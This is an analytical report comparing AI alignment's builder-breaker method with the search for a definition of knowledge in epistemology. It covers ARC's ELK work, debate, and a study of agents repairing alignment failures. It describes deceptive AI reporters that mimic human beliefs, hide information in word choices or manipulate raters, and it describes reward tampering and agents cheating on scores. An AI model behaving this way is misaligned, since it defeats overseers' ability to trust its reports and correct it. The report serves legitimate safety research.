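The builder then proposes that AI assistants help people do science faster, so that human knowledge keeps up with the predictor's. But gradient descent, the automatic procedure that adjusts a network to reduce its errors, may find useful patterns with much less computation than any process that people can follow. For instance, training a model to predict how proteins fold may take far less computation than training one that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. A competitive method can't use much more computation than building the unsafe system would take. Within that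 limit, the best-informed humans might still miss something, and a reporter that simulates them would miss it too.

Since better data did not separate the two reporters, the builder tries to penalise the human simulator for how it works. Training would then minimise

error + λ × complexity,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Both reporters make no errors in training, so the simpler one wins. That might well be the direct translator, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the size of that model is fixed, while the translation gets longer as the predictor's concepts get further from human ones. The breaker can therefore describe a predictor so large and alien that the translation is more complex than the model of human reasoning.

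A more ingenious proposal penalises the reporter for using results that the predictor computes late in its calculations. Suppose a thief blocks the camera with a fake screen, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen later tears. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. The human simulator needs the predictor's results for the whole video, because the torn screen affects what a person would believe.

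The breaker replies with a case in which the thief first tampers with the camera, so well that no person could ever notice, and will steal the diamond only if the tampering works. When the predictor has computed only this much, its calculations don't yet settle whether the thief will take the diamond, but they already settle that people will believe it is safe. A reporter that answers as soon as either the truth or the human belief is settled will be faster than the direct translator, and in this case it will say that the diamond is safe.

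Some of the breaker's replies were weaker. One proposal was to compare the reporter's answers across many situations and penalise inconsistency. Christiano and colleagues argued that a dishonest reporter could probably learn to look consistent, but called their argument "very far from watertight". They also thought penalties for slow computation might work if the questions were chosen cleverly enough. In 2021 Christiano gave a 50% chance that ELK has a solution that works in the worst case, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would change their whole picture of the problem.

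### The 2022 prize

Early in 2022 ARC offered money for new proposals. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win at least $5,000 by defeating every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that the breaker would need a new one. It did not have to solve ELK. ARC reserved $50,000 for an approach that it had not considered and that was either especially promising or took a new idea to break.

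The announcement lists the features of the world that had caused earlier proposals to fail, such as a predictor much larger than the human's model. An entry had to work in a world with all these features at once, or show that they could not occur together. Like the list in CEGIS, this list kept people from answering the latest counterexample in a way that brought back an old problem. ARC also described a general strategy for the breaker, which is to assume that the AI will do exactly what training rewards and then look for a dishonest way to do it.

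In the first round, ARC assessed 30 proposals from 25 people and gave a total of $70,000 to eight of them, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end of the contest, it had received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, $274,000 in all, but nobody won the $50,000 prize.

Sam Marks, who won the largest award in the first round ($20,000), proposed that the reporter's answers should be *continuous*. In one example, a fake screen goes up in front of the camera during each of a series of thefts. It takes one second to go up the first time, and the time halves with each theft. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second, too quick for the camera to catch. The direct translator says every time that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says so for the first nine thefts and then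 says that the diamond is safe. One could therefore penalise any reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little.

ARC replied that a small change in the predictor's state might represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores what it has learned as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its state but reverses the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then have to change a lot, even though the state had barely changed.

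ARC listed sixteen people or teams under another idea, rewarding the reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as working out the predictor's internal state. True answers should help, but a dishonest reporter could also help by hiding information for the second AI in its choice of words. Some entrants prevented this by restricting the reporter to a few fixed answers and checking that they were consistent. ARC then suggested that the reporter could hide the information in its answers about things nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. It accepted that questions about the moon would be easy to ban, but argued that less obvious examples would remain. ARC gave the entrants who had restricted the answers prizes because its reply needed an extra pessimistic assumption about the world.

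The results sorted about 90% of the entries into families according to the counterexample that defeated them. These are four of the others:

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state like a roll of the dice, to choose among stories that fit the video |
| Detect the human simulator by its similarity to a model of human behaviour | The human simulator could be scrambled so that nobody can recognise it |
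| Penalise the reporter for using many parts of the predictor | Working out what people will believe may take fewer parts than working out the truth |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually better predictors | A predictor may start using a completely new way of predicting, with no steps in between |

ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but most of them explored approaches it had already considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how much they would converge. The convergence is only weak evidence that there are few natural ways to attack the problem, because ARC had asked all the entrants to answer the same list of counterexamples and recommended that they read the same report.

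### Looking for the right reasons

After the contest, ARC tried a different approach to the same problem. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* keeps the diamond and the cameras but no longer depends on training a reporter to answer questions. It proposes finding out why the predictor normally predicts that the camera will show a diamond, then checking whether it predicts this for the same reason in a new case. Normally the reason is that the diamond is there. If the reason is that a thief has put a picture in front of the camera, something has gone wrong, and one can raise the alarm without understanding how the trick works.

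ARC therefore needed to explain what it means for a prediction to come out as it does "for the usual reason". Sosa and Zagzebski had needed a similar explanation when they required a belief to be true *because of* the believer's competence or virtue. Neither had a full account of "because". ARC hoped to find a mathematical one by studying *heuristic arguments*, which give a reasonable estimate without a proof. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, discussed the paper "Formalizing the presumption of independence" and the hope that such work would make it possible to define an anomaly.

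Prime numbers show how these arguments work. Among numbers close to a large number n, about one in ln n is prime. If we presume that whether n is prime has nothing to do with whether n + 2 is, the chance that both are prime is about

1/(ln n)².

The sum of these chances over all n grows without limit, so we should expect infinitely many such pairs. Most mathematicians believe this, but nobody has proved it. The same reasoning wrongly suggests that there are infinitely many primes n for which n + 1 is also prime. One of the two numbers is always even, and the only even prime is 2. So a heuristic argument can be reasonable until someone points out a further truth, much like a justification with a defeater. ARC wanted a general method for making such estimates about neural networks and revising them when someone points out a connection they left out.

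### Competing with sampling

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* and ELK were both hard to test. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes trouble turning ELK into experiments on existing models, though the idea made sense philosophically. In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as understanding a neural network's outputs better than one can by running the network on random inputs.

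Random testing is a poor way to find rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of including such an input. ARC had already looked for ways to estimate such small probabilities from a model's internal workings. According to a summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, these methods beat simple random sampling on language models but were not the best methods tried.

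The *Matching Sampling Principle* is ARC's conjecture that one can always estimate a network's behaviour at least as well by analysing how the network works as by random sampling. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by an ARC researcher, states the conjecture for networks with random weights, the adjustable numbers inside them. The conjecture is that for any network design and any degree of precision, there is a "mechanistic" method of estimation that at least matches sampling on average over such networks. The overview acknowledges that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, such a method never assumes that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

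The overview illustrates this with the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose 60 of the first 100 numbers checked score +1 and 40 score −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 20/100, or 0.2, because it relies on the assumption that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones. A mechanistic method might start from the presumption that the two scores are equally common and that the scores are independent of one another. The 100 results then change only their own contribution to the average, so the estimate is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. The true average is very close to zero. If the presumption had been wrong, the estimate could have been terrible, and somebody would have had to explain what the method had missed.

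ARC has an agreed test here that ELK lacked, since anyone can run ARC's method and sampling on the same network and compare their errors. According to the overview, ARC's best method beats sampling at estimating the average output of a simple kind of network with random weights. ARC has also announced a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve on its methods. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, says the methods work for very wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows. The networks that might deceive people are trained ones, and AIcrowd says that getting similar results for those is "remarkably hard".

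To get from random networks to trained ones, ARC relies on what it calls the no-coincidence principle. If a network behaves in a way that a good estimate would make very unlikely, the network must contain some structure that explains the behavior. ARC hopes to find this structure, use it to correct the estimate, and then train the network until its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe is acceptably small. One obstacle is that, as most cryptographers believe, a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn how it works from the finished code. ARC had used this possibility against entries in its own contest. Its answer now is to watch the network throughout training and record each piece of structure as it appears.

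This part of the plan is much less developed. The overview says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of it, and that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag". The no-coincidence principle is also hard to refute, because failing to find an explanation doesn't show that there isn't one.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is now optional in ARC's plan and "mostly on the back burner". According to the overview, the hope of detecting when a model does well for the wrong reasons sounds sensible in English, but nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. The overview's author can't explain how such detection would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many colleagues remain optimistic.

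Christiano has since returned to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC*, written after an AI's attempt to hack the company Hugging Face, he says that penalising bad behaviour in training may produce models that only try harder to avoid the penalty. He thinks recent evidence has made this more likely, which supports the failure story he told about human feedback in 2021.

He describes ARC's research as two bets. One is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour it explains, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%. His 2021 estimate of 25–50% was for a different outcome, that anyone would find a strategy with no plausible failure story, and it set no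 deadline. He calls the current work a "specific and falsifiable technical bet", and says that if it fails, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

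## Does builder-breaker risk the same endless cycle?

Builders and breakers, like epistemologists, propose something general and then look for a case that defeats it. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the alignment researcher Demski (2022) wrote that the game in the ELK report is, to an extent, "just the ordinary philosophical method". He added in a footnote that he meant analytic philosophy especially, the tradition of Gettier and most of his critics. He did not intend the comparison as a warning. He sees the game as cooperative because both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe, with the builder trying not to overlook plans that would work and the breaker trying not to accept ones that would fail.

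Plans and objections both start out informal. Demski suggests that a sign the game is going well is that the breaker can raise only a fiddly technical objection, because a breaker who thought the whole plan was doomed would have given a simpler counterexample. But the case of the professor's birthplace was also a fiddly objection, and Lehrer and Paxson's definition of knowledge was not generally accepted even after they dealt with it. Objections can become technical because a plan is nearly right or because someone has patched it many times.

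### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the method leads people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and may no longer be addressing the real problem.

In his example, developers take a network that has already learned from human data and reward it for approaching a diamond. A breaker might say that the network could come to value the reward itself and tamper with whatever issues it, known as *wireheading*. Turner conjectured that this wouldn't happen early on. The network would start with a concept of diamonds but no detailed model of its own training, so the first rewards would strengthen its interest in diamonds. He admitted that he might be wrong. He objected that people conclude directly from the breaker's story that simple reward training won't work,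 when they could ask under what conditions it would fail and run experiments to see which of the network's concepts the rewards strengthen.

Demski replied that the builder can answer a counterexample with this kind of argument. He compared the game to a search that explores the most promising options first and returns to the others if those go badly, so someone who treats every counterexample as decisive is playing it badly.

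The builder doesn't have to claim that a plan works in the worst case either. Suppose a plan works as long as at least one of ten tossed coins lands heads. "They could all land tails" is a serious objection if human survival depends on the plan, because the chance is 1 in 1,024. With a billion coins, the objection is not worth considering. The breaker can still reply that there are many similar ways for the plan to fail, each improbable but together too likely to ignore. Demski said that if an assumption can be tested, the builder's next move can be to test it.

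Turner accepted much of this. He said he had been criticising the method as he remembered people using it, not an ideal version. But his worry still applies to the ELK report, whose breaker may use any plausible story, however unlikely. It also resembles Williamson's complaint about error-fragile methods, in which one mistaken verdict can permanently eliminate a true theory. One far-fetched story can likewise eliminate a good training method. Demski's advice to go back to abandoned proposals is a sensible remedy, and Weatherson did something similar when he reconsidered JTB.

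A drawback of the probabilistic version is that someone has to estimate how likely a story is, and the stories are about AI systems that don't exist yet. Turner thinks experiments on current systems could reduce much of this uncertainty, and that it is premature to reject an approach because of doubts that an experiment could soon settle. Demski is less hopeful. He compares using current systems to learn about future ones to trying to work out what the land is like beyond the next hill by looking only at this side.

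### Where the two methods are alike

Demski does not develop his comparison with philosophy, so the likenesses and differences that follow are original to this report.

A failure story has the same logical role as a Gettier case, since one imaginary case can refute a general claim. In both fields people decide informally whether a case counts, but they tend to disagree about different things. Everyone agrees that Gettier's story about the ten coins is possible, and the dispute is about whether Smith knows. In a failure story, the outcome is usually obviously bad, and the dispute is about whether it could happen. No one needs a theory of safety to see that an AI should not help a thief and hide the theft. So alignment researchers avoid many disputed verdicts, but they have to judge what is plausible, and those judgements may be no more reliable than verdicts about knowledge.

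Zagzebski's recipe more closely resembles the human simulator, the reporter that says what a person would believe. Demski treats the human simulator as one example of a very general problem. Whatever behaviour people try to teach an AI through feedback, that feedback also fits a model that has learned to predict it and aims to get good ratings. Such a model may manipulate its raters.

| | Zagzebski's recipe | Human simulator |
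|---|---|---|
| Target | Definitions of knowledge as true belief plus X | Schemes that train an AI only on human feedback |
| Weakness | A belief can have X and be false | People can approve of something bad |
| Counterexample | A belief with X that is true by luck | A model that aims at approval |
| Main way out | An X that no false belief can have | Feedback that is never wrong, or a check on how the model works inside |

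Builders have tried to avoid the problem by improving the feedback. Demski describes a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues in which people also give feedback on situations the AI is not currently in, so they can give a low score to a hypothetical situation in which the AI has tampered with its own reward. The breaker can reply that the AI might manipulate the people who judge those situations. This exchange closely resembles those in the ELK report, where each improvement in the human data led to a better-informed human simulator.

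The two recipes don't prove equally much. Zagzebski needs only a possible case, and her story supplies one. The human simulator shows that feedback *allows* a bad model, but not that training would produce one. Demski makes this point about wireheading. Outsiders sometimes think alignment researchers confidently predict it, but the breaker claims only that rewards can't rule it out. Which model training produces depends on the network and the training procedure, and Turner's conjecture about the diamond was a claim about which model that would be.

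The two men also disagreed about how seriously to take this kind of counterexample. Demski suspected that a large enough network already contains, by chance, some part that models the training process, and that training could strengthen this part. Turner answered that the same argument would apply to every *loss function*, the measure of error that training reduces, so none would be safe. He said this did not make the argument less credible, but he doubted that Demski accepted the conclusion. He objected instead that the argument singles out one motivation, when the first steps of training could strengthen many others. Another commenter suggested that the lack of a safe loss function might be the clearest explanation of why alignment is so hard.

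Demski thinks that people will probably need loss functions that depend on what happens inside the network, not only on its outputs. Externalists escaped Zagzebski's argument in a similar way, by looking beyond a person's evidence to how the belief is connected to the facts. In both cases, the hard part is saying which connection is the right one, and ARC ran into that difficulty in its work on predictions made "for the usual reason."

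### A scheme is not a definition

An analysis of knowledge has to be right in both directions, while a safe training scheme has to be right in only one. If K means that someone knows, C that they meet the proposed conditions, S that developers use the scheme and A that the resulting AI is not badly misaligned, the two claims are

- analysis: □(K ↔ C)
- scheme: □(S → A)

The builder's scheme has to work only in plausible cases. The builder can also ignore counterexamples in which someone reaches the goal without meeting the proposed conditions. Lehrer used a counterexample of this type against Clark's ban on false lemmas when he described a man who knows that someone in his office owns a Ford, although one of his premises is false. But another safe way to train an AI is no objection to the builder's scheme.

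Demski's example of how to do this well is a design called a *quantilizer*. Instead of looking for the best possible action, it takes the actions that a person might choose, ranks them by how well they achieve its goal, and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action can then be more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the person. So if a person would cause a catastrophe with probability p, the quantilizer causes one with a probability of at most

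p/q.

If p is one in a million and the quantilizer picks from the top 1%, the limit is one in 10,000. The limit holds whatever counts as a catastrophe, so nobody has to define the word. Calculating it requires knowing how people would act and how often they would cause a catastrophe, which are both empirical questions.

Builders can also change the thing they are making claims about. A philosopher can't save JTB by changing Gettier's case so that Smith checks his own pockets, but a builder who can't understand a finished network can record how it develops during training. Builders can add assumptions about the world if they can defend them, and they can have backup arguments. Demski imagines a plan with three assumptions and three arguments for its safety, each relying on a different pair of assumptions. If any one assumption is false, one argument remains. He warns that accepting weak arguments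 would easily inflate the count. Still, an analysis of knowledge can't have this kind of redundancy, because it is wrong if any of its conditions is unnecessary.

Christiano has said that if he can't find a scheme that works, a convincing account of why none can would also count as a result. Epistemologists can likewise accept that no definition of knowledge works, and Williamson more or less does, but he then has to persuade others that knowledge is worth studying without one. A proof that people can't align powerful AI in a certain way would be useful immediately, because it would be a reason not to build it that way.

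### Does competitiveness bring back the second direction?

A sufficient condition for knowledge or safety is easy to find if nothing else matters. A person whose evidence rules out every possible error surely knows, but this condition fails as a definition because it excludes nearly everything that people know. Similarly, an AI that does nothing is surely safe, but it fails Christiano's test of competitiveness.

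With that test in place, builders can again fail in two ways, by allowing dangerous systems or by sacrificing too much performance. For example, a quantilizer can be made more capable by having it pick from a smaller fraction of the best actions, but this raises the limit on the chance of catastrophe. If it picks from the top millionth in the example above, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. The ELK proposal to have AI assistants speed up human science ran into the same conflict.

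The second constraint is milder than the one on definitions, though. Developers can measure how much extra computing power a scheme needs, or how much performance it loses, without judging any doubtful cases. The constraint also allows for degrees, so a scheme that makes training 5% more expensive might be acceptable, while a definition that excludes 5% of what people know is false. And the limit depends on what other developers do. If governments made every developer bear the same expense, a more expensive scheme would be competitive, but governments can't change whether someone knows something.

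So builders have more freedom than philosophers looking for an analysis. It is easier to judge from particular cases whether that is enough to avoid an endless cycle. In one case, an alignment researcher gave up most of this freedom by asking for a definition.

### Flint's four definitions of knowledge

In May 2021, several months before the ELK report, the independent researcher Alex Flint published a series of posts about what knowledge is at the level of physics. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) explains that he wanted to tell whether a machine has learned more than its makers expected, for example whether a robot vacuum cleaner has worked out how the people in the house behave. Asking the machine doesn't help if it might be deceiving its makers. He therefore wanted necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge to accumulate in a region of space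 that don't assume the region contains an "agent" or a "computer".

His simplest definition was that knowledge accumulates in a region when the region comes to resemble its surroundings, the way a map resembles a coastline. But a map in a computer's memory is a pattern of electrical charges, which doesn't look like a coastline.

The next definition used *mutual information*, which measures how much one can learn about one thing by examining another. If an object is equally likely to be in any of eight places, finding out which takes three yes-or-no questions. If a computer's memory always records the place, someone can read the memory instead of asking, so the memory and the object's location share three bits of information. Under this definition, it no longer matters how the memory represents the place. However, light that bounces off people and buildings leaves tiny physical traces on everything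 it hits, so a rock orbiting the Earth shares an enormous amount of information with human affairs, yet it seems to know nothing about them.

*Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* excludes the rock by considering only information in a system with stable large-scale states, such as a memory cell that counts as "high" or "low" whatever its individual electrons are doing. The present large-scale state of such a system is enough to predict the next one. A camera that merely stores every picture it takes is a counterexample to this definition, because it would have at least as much knowledge as a computer that uses the same pictures to build a model of its surroundings. If the computer then replaced the pictures with the model, it would count as losing knowledge.

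The repair also failed to solve a problem that Flint thought it had solved. Any object shares as much information with itself as it can, so on the earlier definition a rock knows itself perfectly. Flint hoped to avoid this by comparing a machine's large-scale states with its small-scale ones. A reader pointed out that the small-scale state completely determines the large-scale one. Writing I for mutual information and H for *entropy*, the amount of uncertainty about a state, this means that

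I(large; small) = H(large),

whether or not the machine has learned anything about itself. Flint agreed that he had overlooked this.

His last definition tied knowledge to its effect on action. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, he imagines a self-driving go-kart that sees a right turn coming and plans for it. If someone froze the world and replaced the right turn with a left turn, the kart would do worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along, because it had adapted to its surroundings. A simpler kart that drives straight until it hits a wall would do equally well either way, even if it also recorded everything it passed. So the definition correctly doesn't count a recording alone as knowledge. But suppose a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coast, and the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. Nobody's actions ever depend on it, yet knowledge seems to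 have accumulated on board.

Flint ended the series without a definition. The last post reviews some of the philosophical literature, which disappointed him partly because he thought it was too concerned with what words mean. But he too had tested each definition against verdicts about the word "knowledge", and some of those verdicts are hard to reconcile. One reader noted that anyone could retrieve the go-kart's recording and use it, just as they could board the ship and use the map, so it is not obvious why only the map should count as knowledge. Flint could say that the map is easier to use, but then he would have to explain how easy to use something must be to count. Another reader kept the definition in terms of mutual information and accepted that the rock has knowledge, much as Weatherson was willing to say that Smith does.

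In a comment, Flint warned that without practical goals such work ends up in "an endless maze of philosophical examples and counter-examples". His own goal gave him good reason to distrust the definition in terms of action, since a deceptive machine might hide what it knows and act on it much later. But the sinking ship example goes beyond what that goal requires, because the ship's map will never affect anything, and a machine whose knowledge could never affect anything would not be dangerous. To detect deception, it might be enough to ask what the machine *would* do in other circumstances, including ones where somebody reads the map. The counterexample defeats this weaker proposal only if the aim is to capture everything that people call knowledge.

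Four definitions are too few to establish a trend, and Flint did not keep adding clauses to any of them. Still, his posts suggest that AI safety researchers can fall into the same cycle as philosophers if they try to define knowledge. The ELK report avoided part of the problem by using only clear cases of what an AI knows.

### Debate and the arguments nobody can check

Work on *debate*, another proposal for supervising AI, went better. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested having two AIs argue about a question in front of a human judge who could not answer it alone. They hoped it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one, because the honest AI would only need to show the judge the flawed step in the other's argument.

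In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious counterexample that emerged from trials with human debaters. A dishonest debater can use an argument so long and complicated that neither side can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

For example, suppose that n is the product of two huge primes, and Alice claims that n is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of n into a million ranges, each far too large to search, and says of every range that it contains no factor of n. One of these million claims is false. Bob can quickly test whether n is prime and find that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a quick way to find them, so he can't tell the judge which claim is false. If the judge sides with Alice whenever Bob can't identify a mistake, she can win with a lie, but if the judge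 rejects every argument of this kind, debaters will lose when they use one to defend something true.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a repair in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach something simple enough for a person to judge. Bob can now give each of Alice's million claims a probability of 999,999 in a million, which means he expects one of them to be false but doesn't say which. Alice can't exploit his estimates, because she doesn't know which one it is either.

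Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without needing much more computing power than the opponent. The main assumption, *stability*, is roughly that a true claim must have some supporting argument whose conclusion would not change much if the probabilities of its steps changed slightly. Alice's argument is not stable, even for a number that really is prime. If each of a million independent steps has a probability of 999,999 in a million instead of 1, the probability that they are all true falls from 100% to about 37%. This is not a problem for primes, because every prime also has a short proof that it is prime. But for some important truths, every available argument may be unstable.

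The theorem also depends on people judging the simplest claims well enough, and it is about which strategies can win, not which ones AIs will learn in training. A breaker can still attack all of these points. Even so, researchers responded to the 2020 counterexample by turning an informal hope about lies into a precisely defined game, as cryptographers had done with secrecy, rather than just adding a clause. The stability condition is there because the proof needs it, like the conditions that Lakatos's teacher took from Cauchy's proof. A new failure story cannot refute the theorem, but it could show that one of the assumptions is false in a case that matters.

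### Failures that researchers can measure

Existing models already show some alignment failures, and researchers have tests for them, so nobody needs to imagine a case. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported on AI agents' attempts to correct ten such failures in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The failures included deception, unsupported claims, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). The work was part of a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic.

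Five agents, each powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, use it on a small model for about half an hour, receive a score and try again. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

If a model went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test, for instance, the method had achieved half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests, which multiplies them together and takes the corresponding root. A method that achieved nothing on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others, so an agent could not succeed by repairing one fault and bringing back another that the tests covered.

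Chen and colleagues also kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents. On all ten hidden tests, the agents' best method did better than no training. Most of the gains carried over to larger models and to open-ended conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. When the agents worked with only one visible test, their results did not generalise, as one would expect from overfitting.

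Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky.

The agents' methods became more complex over time for all ten failures, as definitions did when Drucker and Mahowald had language models repair them. But the methods' scores kept improving, whereas the definitions' accuracy soon levelled off. Complexity doesn't seem to have caused the improvement, since more complex methods did not reliably score higher than simpler ones from the same stage of a run. Chen and colleagues also identified cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, most often by running the same method again in the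 hope of scoring higher by chance.

This study also had a counterpart to competitiveness. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, which it measured with tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. However, these tests were small and could detect only large losses. All ten winning methods passed, even though they all lowered the model's score on the instruction test, five of them by about 10 to 12 percentage points.

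With agreed tests like these, a cycle of proposal and correction can make steady progress without arguments about whether a story is plausible. But the study leaves out the problems Christiano wanted the builder-breaker method for. Chen and colleagues contrast their ten failures with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. They also point out that rare or unknown failures have no benchmarks, so agents would have nothing to improve. The breaker still has to think of such a failure before anyone can write a test for it.

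Even the measurable failures depend on some idea of what a model knows. Chen and colleagues describe deception as stating something that the model "privately knows to be false when pressured". Their tests for this come mainly from MASK, a benchmark that elicits a model's belief with a neutral question and then checks whether the model says something different under pressure. This is a reasonable test for models that answer honestly when they have no reason to lie, but a model that gave the same false answer in both situations would pass.
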